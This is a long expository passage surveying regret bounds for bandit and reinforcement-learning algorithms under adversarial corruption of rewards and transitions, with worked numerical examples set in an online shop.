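Random draws protect a learner only if the adversary has to commit before seeing them. An adversary that sees the draw can wait to tamper until the learner draws an arm it rarely chooses. For example, if the learner shows the lamp with probability 0.01, changing the lamp's reward by 1 when it is shown moves its importance-weighted estimate by 100.

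Over 10,000 rounds, the lamp is displayed about 100 times. With a budget of 100, the adversary can falsify the reward each time and shift the estimated total by 10,000, as much as if it had falsified the lamp's reward in every round. C now stands for the strong budget.

### Hiding the best arm

Arm elimination with margins widened for a known C still works, because it doesn't rely on randomness. Wang and colleagues prove that its regret is of order Σₐ log T/Δ(a) + KC.

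Under weak corruption the extra regret can be as low as order C, so the adversary can increase it by a factor of K by waiting until the learner has drawn its action. Wang and colleagues also prove that no learner can avoid this factor. Suppose one of ten products earns exactly 0.1 in every round, the others earn nothing, and C is 1,000. Whenever the learner shows the good product, the adversary replaces the 0.1 with 0, which it can do 10,000 times before using up C. In the first 50,000 rounds, the learner can show at most five products 10,000 times or more. If the good product is one of those shown fewer than 10,000 times, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost 0.1 in more than 40,000 rounds, a total of over 4,000.

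### The price of not knowing the budget

Not knowing C makes the problem much harder. By the steering argument, an adversary can use tampering of order R to force linear regret on any learner whose regret on honest data is R. Suppose a learner guarantees regret of order T^α + C^β for every C without knowing C. Its regret on honest data is at most of order T^α, so tampering of order T^α is enough to raise its regret to order T. The guarantee must also hold in this case, so (T^α)^β must be at least of order T, which means β ≥ 1/α.

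| Regret without tampering | Smallest possible tampering term | C at which the bound reaches T, for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| √T | C² | 1,000 |
| T^(2/3) | C^(3/2) | 10,000 |
| T^(3/4) | C^(4/3) | 31,600 |

When the adversary tampers after seeing the action, a learner whose regret on honest data grows only as a power of log T cannot have a tampering term of the form C^β for any β. Under weak corruption, BARBAT's regret combines a log² T term with a term linear in C, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C.

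Even under weak corruption, not knowing C sometimes worsens the best guarantee a learner can achieve. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves this for a seller who prices items with varying features, if the guarantee must hold with probability 1 − 1/T. The result applies even to attacks fixed in advance.

### A safety margin that shrinks

Fixed margins protect a learner only up to the budget it assumes. Wang and colleagues' phased algorithm has no such sharp limit, and it achieves √T and C² without knowing C. It divides the rounds into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and assumes some budget in each phase. In every phase it proceeds as follows:

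1. Share the rounds equally among the remaining arms.
2. Average each arm's rewards from this phase alone.
3. Drop every arm that looks worse than the leader, after allowing for chance and for tampering up to the assumed budget.

The assumed budget starts at √T/K, which keeps the cost of caution to order √T per phase. In later phases it halves each time.

The best arm survives as long as the assumed budget is at least C. The adversary may get it dropped in a later phase, but those phases are too long for a limited budget to shift the averages much. Suppose there are ten products, a million visitors and a C of 50. When the assumed budget falls below 50, a phase has at least T/C = 20,000 rounds, so each remaining product gets at least 2,000 displays. Tampering of 50 then shifts an average by at most 0.025. A product that displaces the best one is therefore at most about 0.05 worse, apart from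 chance, and loses the shop at most about 50,000 clicks, or 2KC², over a million visitors. Mistakes in even later phases do less damage because those phases are longer.

The full bound is of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors. Its proof covers budgets C up to √T/K, which is 100 in this example. Wang and colleagues treat larger budgets as trivial, but KC² doesn't reach T, which is a million here, until C is about 316. For budgets between 100 and 316, only a bound of order K²C² follows.

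### Letting the rewards choose the margin

Wang and colleagues take another approach, model selection, and run about log₂ T copies of arm elimination with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on. A master bandit algorithm treats the copies as arms and learns which one to follow. Ideally it settles on the copy whose assumed budget is just above C. Depending on the master, the expected regret is of order KC√T or √(KC) T^(2/3).

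For two products and a million visitors, the bounds compare as follows, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of regret | C = 10 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination, C known | √(KT) + KC | 1,430 | 1,610 | 3,410 |
| Phases, C unknown | √(KT) + KC² | 1,610 | 21,400 | no guarantee |
| Model selection, C unknown | KC√T | 20,000 | 200,000 | no guarantee |
| Model selection, C unknown | √(KC) T^(2/3) | 44,700 | 141,000 | 447,000 |

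The phased algorithm has the smallest bound when the budget C is below about 370, and the last method does above that. The KC√T bound is never the smallest of the three in the range where it guarantees anything. The learner doesn't know even roughly how large C is, so it can't tell which method to pick.

### A continuous range of arms

The shop might instead choose any price between 0 and 1. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023) study this kind of problem in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, where two arms' mean rewards differ by at most the distance between the arms. Their learner tries a few arms, treats nearby ones as similar, and looks more closely at promising regions. When C is known, it also widens its margins to account for the corruption.

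The difficulty depends on how many arms are nearly as good as the best. If the arms are prices, and it takes about 1/r intervals of width r to cover those whose expected reward is within r of the best, the regret is of order T^(2/3) + √(CT). No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors under strong corruption.

The second term follows from the same hiding strategy. Suppose one interval beats the others by r. The adversary can hide it for C/r plays, and the learner has about 1/r intervals to search, so the search takes about C/r² rounds. When r = √(C/T), the search takes all T rounds, and the learner loses about rT = √(CT).

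For a million rounds and a C of 100, the bound is of order 20,000. A learner that doesn't know C again faces linear regret once C reaches the order of its regret on honest data. For the same number of rounds and the same C, Kang and colleagues use model selection to get a bound of order 100,000. Under weak corruption, a version of the layered race achieves a bound of 46,400 without knowing C.

They also ran simulations with three reward functions, 50,000 or 60,000 rounds, and C set to 0, 3,000 or 4,500. One attack pushed the rewards of nearly optimal arms below those of the worst arm, and the other replaced rewards outside a target region with noise. Each attack acted with probability one half when the learner played an arm in the affected region. Averaged over 20 runs, the undefended algorithm's regret grew linearly at C = 3,000, while the regret of both robust algorithms stayed sublinear.

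The layered algorithm did best, although its theory covers only weak corruption. This result is consistent with the theory because the attacks were timed by the arm's position. An adversary defeats layered designs by saving its budget for rounds in which a slow layer is running, and these attacks didn't use that strategy.

### Adversarial rewards with false reports

An adversary may set the clean rewards and also falsify them after the learner draws an action. *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sends data over one of several network routes. The delays follow no fixed pattern, and an attacker who detects packets on a route can flood it to slow them further.

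Exp3 is not safe against this adversary. Yang and colleagues study learners that make no allowance for an attacker and have regret of order √T in every two-armed problem. For any ε below 1/8, tampering of order T^(1/2+2ε) can raise such a learner's regret to order T^(1−ε). Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, about 16,000 units of tampering can raise regret to about 250,000. The steering argument gives a stronger result, with linear regret for tampering of order √T.

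Yang and colleagues left open whether the learner must know the budget or only that an attacker exists. Steering partly answers this. No single learner can have sublinear regret against every sublinear budget, because an adversary can defeat it with tampering on the order of the learner's own regret on untampered data. But a learner can prepare for any one budget without knowing whether the adversary will use it.

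For a known C, they modify Exp3 so that its regret is of order √(KT log K) + KC log T. The learner adds a bonus to some rewards before it divides them by the arm's probability. For each arm it keeps a record q of how low the probability has been when the arm came up, starting at 1. If the arm comes up with a probability p below q, the bonus is

min(C(1 − p/q), 1).

The learner then lowers the record to p. (If the cap of 1 applies, the bonus already offsets any possible tampering in that round, and the record falls only to (1 − 1/C)q.)

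Without the cap, dividing the bonus by p adds C(1/p − 1/q) to the arm's estimated total. These amounts telescope, so they add up to C(1/q − 1) once the record has fallen to q. Tampering in rounds when the probability was at least q can lower the estimate by at most C/q, so the bonuses make up for all but at most C of it.

The bonuses add little to the regret because the learner weights each estimate by the arm's probability, which cancels the division by that probability. The added regret is therefore the sum of the undivided bonuses, at most about C ln(1/q) per arm, where q is the arm's lowest probability so far. If C is 100 and q is 0.1%, an arm's bonuses add at most about 690 to the regret, even though they raise its estimated total by almost 100,000.

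### Weighting observations by uncertainty

In a linear bandit with d features, one false reward can distort the estimates of many arms. If each of d products has its own feature, the problem is a plain bandit with d arms, so the unavoidable KC term becomes dC.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, match this with a regret of order d√T + dC when C is known. Their guarantee holds even if the set of available products changes every round. The algorithm they start from extends UCB. It estimates the feature weights by regression and calculates an uncertainty for a product with features x,

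u(x) = √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

The matrix Σ grows with every observation, so the uncertainty u(x) is largest for feature combinations the learner has rarely tried. The learner chooses the product with the highest sum of estimated reward and βu(x), where β allows for errors in the regression.

An observation's influence on the regression is also proportional to u(x), so a false reward does the most damage when the product is unfamiliar. An earlier method made β large enough for the worst case and had a tampering term of order dC√T. With ten features, a million rounds and a C of 100, that term is about a million, as large as the number of rounds.

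He and colleagues instead give each observation the weight

w = min(1, α/u(x)).

Tampering that changes a reward by c adds at most wu(x)|c| to β, which never exceeds α|c|. All the tampering together therefore adds at most αC. With α = √d/C, this is √d, the same order as the allowance for ordinary noise, so β stays of order √d.

The learner pays for this protection by learning more slowly about unfamiliar products. Each observation reduces the remaining uncertainty, and a standard argument bounds the sum of wu² over all rounds by order d, up to logarithms. The regret is at most about 2β times the sum of u, which splits into two parts:

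- In rounds with full weight, the sum of u is at most of order √(dT). Multiplying by β gives d√T.
- In the other rounds, wu = α, so u = wu²/α. These terms add up to at most order d/α, and multiplying by β gives dC.

For example, suppose ten products have one feature each and C is 100, so α is about 0.03. The first display of a product counts for about 3% of a full observation. The weight rises as the learner's uncertainty about the product falls, and after roughly 2,000 displays of the product, each new one counts in full.

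If C is unknown, the learner can set α for a budget of √T. This keeps its regret of order d√T as long as C is at most √T, but gives no protection against larger C. He et al. prove that this limit is unavoidable, because tampering of order R/d can force linear regret on a learner whose regret on untampered data is at most R. With ten features and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000, so a C of order 1,000 is enough to force linear regret. A learner that knew C was 1,000 would have regret of order 20,000. The learner doesn't need the exact value of C, as *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) points out, because an upper bound is sufficient, but an overestimate can raise the regret bound.

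Weak corruption again allows better regret bounds. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound of order d√T + d^(3/2)C for a learner that doesn't know C, when the available actions change according to a Markov chain.

### What random draws save in linear bandits

Liu and colleagues showed that for linear bandits with random rewards, the best possible regret is of order d√T + √d C under weak corruption and d√T + dC under strong corruption, where C is the corresponding corruption budget.

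The algorithm eliminates actions in epochs. Within each epoch, it draws actions from a fixed distribution that keeps the uncertainty about every remaining action low. A false reward of size 1 can count in another action's estimate with a weight as large as d, but the average weight over the random draw is at most √d. An adversary that commits before the draw is limited to this average, while one that waits to see the action can tamper when the weight is largest. The learner has to make a fresh draw every round, whereas earlier algorithms of this type fixed only the number of times to play each action.

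When an adversary also chooses the clean rewards, Liu and colleagues achieve the same rate under weak corruption, but only √(d³T) + dC under strong corruption. They keep the weights on single observations small by working in a space with about d² dimensions instead of d, which multiplies the first term by √d. It remained open whether d√T + dC was possible.

### A radius for every action

Di and Gu answered this question in 2026. In standard importance weighting, the weight that action i's estimate puts on the observed reward is bounded by a product of two factors, one depending on i and the other on the drawn action j. The factor for j can be as large as 1/√pⱼ, so when a rare action is drawn, a single false reward can disturb the estimates of all related actions.

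Di and Gu give every action a radius rᵢ of at least 1 and change the weight to

k(i, j) = xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ/rⱼ, where G = Σₗ (pₗ/rₗ)xₗxₗᵀ.

The vectors xᵢ are rescaled features. Without tampering, the estimates are still correct on average, because averaging over the draw produces G, which cancels G⁻¹. The algorithm chooses the radii rᵢ so that xᵢᵀG⁻¹xᵢ is at most rᵢ² for every action. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |k(i, j)| is at most rᵢrⱼ/rⱼ = rᵢ, whichever action was drawn. A further correction makes each false reward count only once in the learner's own estimated reward, and raises this bound to 3rᵢ.

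The radii never shrink, so tampering that totals C can shift an action's estimated total by at most 3C times its final radius. The learner offsets this with a bonus proportional to the radius. If the actions share no features, the condition on the radii requires rᵢ to be at least 1/pᵢ. The radius then plays the same role as 1/q in the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, and the bonus grows when an action's probability reaches a new low. In the general case, each increase in the bonus adds to the regret only in proportion to the action's current probability. Di and Gu bound the total added regret by order dC, up to logarithms, by tracking the determinant of a matrix that defines all the radii.

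For K actions, the regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC with high probability, even against an adaptive adversary. Di and Gu report that they audited the proofs and that two language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed the core algorithm and the main proof strategy.

The table applies the rates for a known C to ten features, a million rounds and a C of 1,000, without constants and logarithms.

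| Clean rewards | Corruption | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or adversarial | weak | d√T + √d C | 13,200 |
| Random | strong | d√T + dC | 20,000 |
| Adversarial | strong (Liu and colleagues) | √(d³T) + dC | 41,600 |
| Adversarial | strong (Di and Gu) | d√T + dC | 20,000 |

To reach the last rate for a continuous set of actions, Di and Gu replace the set with a fine grid. In this example the grid could need about 10⁶³ points, so no computer could run the algorithm. Liu and colleagues' method runs in polynomial time, but its regret is of order d³√T + d^(5/2)C, which exceeds a million here. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret d√T + dC for general action sets is still open. Even with a short list of actions, Di and Gu's learner must solve a difficult optimization problem every round, and they don't yet have a solver with proven guarantees. They also leave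 open the best possible regret when C is unknown.

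## What happens when the learner's actions lead to new states?

In a bandit problem, each round starts afresh. But a visit to the shop has several steps, and what each page shows affects which page the visitor opens next. An adversary can interfere with the rewards, the visitors' movements between pages, or both. A learner can cope with arbitrary rewards and limited interference with the movements. If the adversary controls every movement, the number of visits needed to learn can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a visit.

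### Episodes, policies and occupancy measures

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The learner goes through K episodes of H steps each, so K no longer stands for the number of arms. At each step, the learner sees its current state, such as the page the visitor is on, and picks one of A actions. It then incurs a loss between 0 and 1 and moves to a new state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state, and regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy. For now, S is the total number of states across all H steps.

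Suppose a visit has two steps. On the home page, the shop shows the kettle or the lamp with equal probability. Of the visitors who see the kettle, 60% go to the basket page, compared with 20% of those who see the lamp, so 40% of all visitors reach it. If the shop offers a discount on that page a quarter of the time and a gift otherwise, 10% of all visits include a discount and 30% include a gift.

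These frequencies form the policy's occupancy measure. It gives each state s and action a the probability q(s, a) that an episode passes through s and the learner takes a there. The policy can be read off from it, since 10/(10 + 30) is again a quarter. *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition* (2020) gives the two conditions that every occupancy measure must satisfy. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, and the probability of being in a state equals the probability of having moved there. For the basket page, the second condition is

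q(basket, discount) + q(basket, gift) = 0.6 q(home, kettle) + 0.2 q(home, lamp).

### Why adversarial losses remain learnable

A policy's expected loss is Σ q(s, a)ℓ(s, a), which is linear in q but not in the policy's action probabilities, because changing the policy on the home page also changes how often the learner reaches each later page. If the transition probabilities are fixed, the set of allowed q is fixed too, so learning a policy becomes choosing a point from that set, with a new linear loss each episode. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses this to rewrite the regret as that of a standard online problem.

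If the learner knows the transitions, it can proceed much like Exp3:

1. Choose the q in the set that minimizes η times the estimated total loss plus the penalty Σ q ln q, which discourages extreme choices.
2. Read off the policy and follow it for one episode.
3. For every state and action on the path, add ℓ(s, a)/q(s, a) to the estimated total loss.

The proof also resembles that of Exp3. The penalty varies by at most H ln(SA/H) over the whole set, and dividing by q(s, a) adds variance that contributes at most ηSA/2 per episode. The regret is therefore at most

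H ln(SA/H)/η + ηKSA/2,

which is √(2HSAK ln(SA/H)) for the best η. With ten steps, 20 states, two actions and a million episodes, this is about 33,000, while the largest possible loss is 10 million. Exp3 with one arm for each of the 2²⁰ deterministic policies would have a bound of about 54 million, which guarantees nothing.

A learner that doesn't know the transitions has to estimate them, so it doesn't know exactly which set it is choosing from. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019) keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities and divides each loss by the largest probability of a visit within that range. The regret is of order HS√(AK), or 283,000 in the example. The lower bound is of order H√(SAK), or 63,000. *B²OMD* (2026) explains that this bound applies even if the learner sees all the losses, because the problems used to prove it differ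 only in their transitions.

Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, finally matched this lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm estimates how much loss its errors about the transitions cause and adds that estimate to the losses it minimizes. It also keeps counting each observed loss in later episodes, with a weight that shrinks at a rate set by how often the same state and action would come up, so it doesn't have to divide by that unknown probability. If they would come up in 1% of episodes, the weights add up to about 100, which has the same effect as dividing the loss by 0.01.

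The new bound has a second term that grows with K only through logarithmic factors but is very large even when K is small. In the example, this term is about 320 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so the guarantee becomes informative only after far more than a million episodes.

If there are too many states to list, d features can describe them instead, as in linear MDPs. For these, *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm with regret of order d⁵H^(9/2)√K over K episodes of H steps each. With ten features and ten steps, this bound falls below the largest possible total loss only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

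### A bandit problem at every state

Optimizing over whole occupancy measures takes a lot of computation. Policy optimization instead runs a separate bandit algorithm at each state. Each action's loss includes the expected loss over the rest of the episode under the learner's current policy. The total regret is the sum of the regrets at each state, weighted by the probability that the best policy visits that state. This argument also needs fixed transitions, because otherwise the weights would change from one episode to the next.

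*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) showed that such an algorithm can also have lower regret when the losses are easy. If the losses are random and one policy is clearly best, the regret U grows only like log² K. If an adversary changes the losses by a total of C, the regret on the changed losses is of order U + √(UC), the same form as the bound for Tsallis-INF. But Li and colleagues also prove that some regret from learning the transitions is unavoidable, even if the losses are the same in every episode.

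### A limited amount of tampering with transitions

Now suppose the process has fixed transitions and random rewards, but an adversary can change both in some episodes. The learner still sees its true state. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first sublinear regret bounds for this problem.

The defences for bandits don't carry over directly. Arm elimination tries all remaining actions equally often, which works badly when success takes several correct actions in a row. If a visitor buys only after ten correct offers, and the shop picks each offer at random from two options, it makes a sale about once in 1,024 visits. Lykouris and colleagues prove that plain elimination can have regret exponential in H. Algorithms that extend UCB explore long sequences efficiently, but an adversary can easily mislead them.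 Their new algorithm combines the two approaches and uses copies that tolerate different amounts of tampering.

Its bound multiplies the ordinary regret by C + 1, where C is the number of corrupted episodes, so it guarantees nothing once C is of order √K. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead define C by how much the tampering changes expected rewards and transitions. They reduced the regret to order √K + C without requiring the learner to know C, which matches a lower bound in its dependence on C.

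The table gives the rates for a million episodes in which the total reward lies between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on S, A and H. The middle row is another bound that Wei and colleagues cite for comparison.

| Order of regret, C unknown | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√K + C² | 111,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| √((1 + C)K) | 10,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
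| √K + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues take an algorithm that needs to know C and run several copies of it at once, each assuming a different limit on C. With a million episodes, the first copy might assume that C is at most 1,024, and the limit doubles with each further copy, to 2,048, 4,096 and so on. The learner picks a copy at random for each episode, choosing the first with probability about 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8. As in the layered race, each copy receives only its share of the tampering. The copy that assumes a C of 4,096 therefore has to withstand only about 512, as do the other copies.

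The algorithm detects a wrong assumption by comparing the rewards the copies earn. If the first copy earns 0.6 per episode and the third earns 0.7, the difference over a million episodes is 100,000. If chance and the first copy's regret bound can't explain a difference that large, then C must be larger than 1,024, and the algorithm drops the first copy and restarts with the others. Until then, no copy can have earned much less than one whose assumption is correct, because the algorithm would have detected the gap.

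This works only under weak corruption. A bandit problem is a one-step MDP, so under strong corruption, a learner that doesn't know C and has regret of order √K on honest data must again have a tampering term of order at least C² in its regret bound.

### Competing on the clean or the corrupted process

Wei and colleagues measure regret on the clean process. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, measure it on the process that actually ran, with the changed losses and transitions. Their algorithm's regret by this measure is of order √K + Cᴾ, where Cᴾ is the amount of tampering with transitions alone. The bound no longer depends on tampering with losses, because the algorithm already allows for arbitrary losses.

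Regret on the corrupted process and regret on the clean process differ by at most order Cᴾ + Cᴸ, where Cᴸ measures the tampering with losses. With a million episodes, a Cᴾ of 100 and a Cᴸ of 100,000, the bound is of order 1,100 on the corrupted process and 101,100 on the clean process. The result of Jin and colleagues implies the √K + C rate on the clean process. That rate doesn't imply their result, because converting the clean bound to the corrupted process leaves the Cᴸ term in place.

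The algorithm first widens its margins for the estimated transitions by order Cᴾ/n after n visits, much as the earlier arm-elimination algorithm does when C is known. The wider margins aren't enough, because the learner also divides losses by u, an upper bound on the probability of reaching a state. If the adversary suddenly sends visitors to a page far more often than u, the learner overestimates the losses there and may avoid a good page.

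The error in one episode can be as large as that episode's tampering divided by u. A bonus of that size would correct it, but the learner doesn't know when the tampering happens, so it adds the largest possible bonus, 4H/u, in the first Cᴾ/(2H) episodes in which u falls within each range, such as from 1/8 to 1/4. In total, these bonuses are large enough to offset the errors, whenever they occur. Since the learner reaches the state with an estimated probability of at most u, the bonuses add at most 2Cᴾ to its regret per state and range. The algorithm requires Cᴾ as an input, but Jin and colleagues also give a general method that removes this requirement.

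### When the adversary chooses every transition

If the adversary can change the transitions without limit, Cᴾ can be of order HK, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The same policy might reach the basket page in 90% of visits one day and 10% the next. The policy then no longer has a single occupancy measure, and the set of possible occupancy measures changes every episode in ways the learner can't see.

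Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the best policy also needs memory. In a shop version of it, the first, third and fifth of five visitors reach the checkout through the kitchen page and buy only if offered free delivery. The other two come through the garden page and buy only if offered a gift. The best policy that uses only the current page always offers free delivery and loses two of the five sales, while a policy that also uses the previous page can make all five.

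Remembering the previous page helps the learner here because it reveals which transitions the adversary has chosen. If the transitions and losses were fixed, the learner would need only the current page.

Estimating average transitions doesn't solve the problem, because a learner that knew them perfectly would still choose the worse policy. On average, 60% of these visitors come through the kitchen page, free delivery leads to a sale 60% of the time, and a gift does so 40% of the time. If every visit followed these averages, the policy with a memory would sell to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of visitors, and always offering free delivery would sell to 60%, so the learner would always offer free delivery.

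### A hidden code

Regret must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, even against memoryless policies. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proved a lower bound of order min(√(2ᴴK), K), where H is the length of an episode and K is the number of episodes. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) extended this bound to any number of states and actions in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*.

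In this construction, the adversary picks a secret code of H actions. Each step has a good state and a bad state. The learner stays in the good states as long as it follows the code, and a single wrong action sends it to the bad states for the rest of the episode. But in every episode the adversary tosses new coins to decide which of the two states is the good one at each step, so the learner can't tell from the states whether it has made a mistake. The only information comes from the final loss, which is slightly lower on average when the learner has followed the full code.

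This is a bandit problem with Aᴴ arms, one for each possible code. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 codes, and the regret over a million episodes is of order √(1,024 × 1,000,000), or 32,000. With 30 steps, there are about a billion codes, so a million episodes are too few to learn anything useful. From here on, S is the number of states available at each step. Schlisselberg and colleagues show that the best possible regret against policies without memory is of order √(AᴴSK), leaving out logarithms and powers of H.

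The exponential factor disappears if the learner sees the full transition probabilities after each episode. The learner's regret is then of order √(H³S²AK log A), even if it sees only the losses on its own path. With 30 steps, two states, two actions and a million episodes, this is about 390,000, compared with a largest possible loss of 30 million. The algorithm keeps a weight for each of the Aᴴˢ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁸ in this example. The paper cites a 2013 result showing that sublinear regret is computationally hard to achieve in this setting, even if the learner also sees all the losses.

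### Competing with policies that remember everything

A policy with memory is a much more demanding benchmark. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) gives a simple example. An opponent tosses a fair coin at each of H steps and shows the learner each result. Only the learner's guess of the final toss counts, and no learner can be right more than half the time on average.

In hindsight, however, the first H − 1 tosses can identify the episode. If no other episode has the same sequence, a policy chosen in hindsight can store the correct final guess for it. For fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, the best such policy is right at least three quarters of the time on average, so the regret is at least K/4. With 22 steps, this bound holds for the first million episodes. The benchmark does well here by memorizing random data, which does not help with future episodes.

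Wang and colleagues nevertheless found an algorithm whose regret against all policies with a memory is of order

√((SA)ᴴK),

up to logarithms. It assumes that the adversary fixes all transitions and losses before the first episode, which avoids the question of policy regret. For each path through an episode, it keeps an estimate of the total loss. The probability of a path is the product of the learner's action probabilities and the adversary's transition probabilities. After an episode, the algorithm divides the observed loss by the learner's part of this product, apart from a small constant that limits the variance. What remains, on average, is the loss times the adversary's part, which is all that is needed to evaluate any other policy. The learner never has to estimate the transitions themselves.

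A policy with memory must specify its actions for up to Sᴴ sequences of states, so the penalty that keeps it from changing too quickly is of order Sᴴ/η. Dividing by action probabilities adds variance of order ηAᴴ per episode. Choosing η to balance these two terms over K episodes gives the bound √((SA)ᴴK).

With two states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)ᴴ is 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, so the bound is larger than K until K reaches about a million episodes. After 100 million episodes, the bound is about 10 million, or a loss of 0.1 per episode. With 20 steps, (SA)ᴴ is about 1.1 trillion.

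Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret of √((SA)ᴴK)/128 when K exceeds 4(SA)ᴴ log K, which is about 76 million episodes in the ten-step example. Below that threshold, the regret of any algorithm can be linear in K, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth in H unless the adversary has less freedom or the benchmark is weaker.

One weaker benchmark is the value of a game in which the adversary is the other player. This value is the reward per episode that a learner who knew the rules could guarantee against the best possible opponent. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) gives an algorithm whose regret against such a benchmark is of order √K over K episodes, up to smaller factors. But a learner can meet this benchmark without exploiting the mistakes of an opponent who plays badly.

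### Only a few adversarial steps

An adversary may control only part of an episode. For example, an outside company might run the shop's payment page and send customers wherever it likes, while the rest of the site works normally. Under a corruption budget, one such step per episode is enough to make C of order K. Schlisselberg and colleagues instead assume that the transitions are adversarial at Λ known steps and fixed at all the others, while the losses may be adversarial at every step.

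Their method recovers a fixed set by separating what the adversary does from what the learner does. Suppose the shop's policy brings a visitor to the payment page in half of all visits. If the payment company then sends the visitor to the order page, the shop offers a warranty there with probability 0.8. The product, 0.4, is the same in every episode. The actual probability of a warranty offer also depends on how often the company sends visitors to the order page. If the company sends all of them there one day and 10% the next, the probability falls from 0.4 to 0.04.

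The number 0.4 is part of what they call a conditioned occupancy measure. It gives the probability of reaching a state and taking an action there, provided the adversary makes a particular sequence of moves. The ordinary occupancy measure is

q(s, a) = Σ꜀ μ(s, a, c)ρ(c),

where c runs over the possible sequences of states, actions and outcomes at the adversarial steps. Only ρ(c), the probability of the adversary's part, changes between episodes. The learner can therefore optimize μ over a fixed set and treat ρ(c) times the loss as an adversarial loss. It doesn't need to know ρ(c), because the frequency with which it observes c already includes it.

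Each adversarial step multiplies the number of sequences, so the regret is exponential in Λ instead of H. Its main term is H√(FK), up to logarithms, where F depends on which steps are adversarial and on the benchmark. The table gives F for two states and two actions. With ten steps, at most nine transitions between states can be adversarial.

| Λ | Separate steps, policies with a memory: S^(2Λ+1)A^(Λ+1) | Consecutive steps, policies with a memory: S^(Λ+2)A^(Λ+1) | Consecutive steps, policies without a memory: S³A^(Λ+1) |
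|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 5 | 131,072 | 8,192 | 512 |
| 9 | – | 2,097,152 | 8,192 |

(The paper's abstract has S^(Λ+1) in the middle formula, but its theorem has S^(Λ+2).)

Consider a million episodes of ten steps each, with two consecutive adversarial steps per episode and a benchmark with a memory. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is about 113,000, and learning the ordinary transitions adds about 283,000. The total is about 4% of the largest possible loss.

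A benchmark without memory lowers the bound because the learner can choose its whole plan for the adversarial block at once. One episode then provides information about every plan that would have taken the same actions. This version takes far more computation, and Schlisselberg and colleagues don't know whether an efficient version exists.

If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run a copy of the algorithm for every possible set of adversarial steps and use Exp3 to choose among the copies. If two of ten steps are adversarial, that takes up to 45 copies. This adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the regret, which Schlisselberg and colleagues think is unlikely to be the best possible.

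### Q-learning with falsified rewards

Regret is not the only way to judge a learner. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs without a fixed end, tries to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Each step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor γ below 1. After receiving reward r and moving to state s′, the algorithm updates

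Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)],

where α sets how quickly it learns. A single enormous false reward can therefore ruin the estimate, and later updates carry the error to other states.

In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2026) study an adversary that can replace each reward with probability ε. The false reward can be any number and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The adversary does not alter the transitions between states.

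The algorithm stores all rewards for each state and action and replaces r with a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the most extreme values. If this mean is outside a plausible range, the algorithm uses 0 instead. This second check is necessary because a trimmed mean occasionally fails, and one very bad value could spoil everything learned before it.

After T steps, the largest error in Q is, with high probability, of order 1/√T plus

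σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)),

where σ bounds the size and spread of the honest rewards, and λ is the frequency of the rarest state and action. Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second.

A lower bound of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) shows that the √ε is unavoidable. Suppose that 1% of the rewards a learner sees are 10 and the rest are 0. The honest reward may always be 0, with an adversary adding the tens. Or the honest reward may be 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, with the adversary imitating it. The data look the same, but the true mean is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.1 in every step adds up to a difference of 1 in Q.

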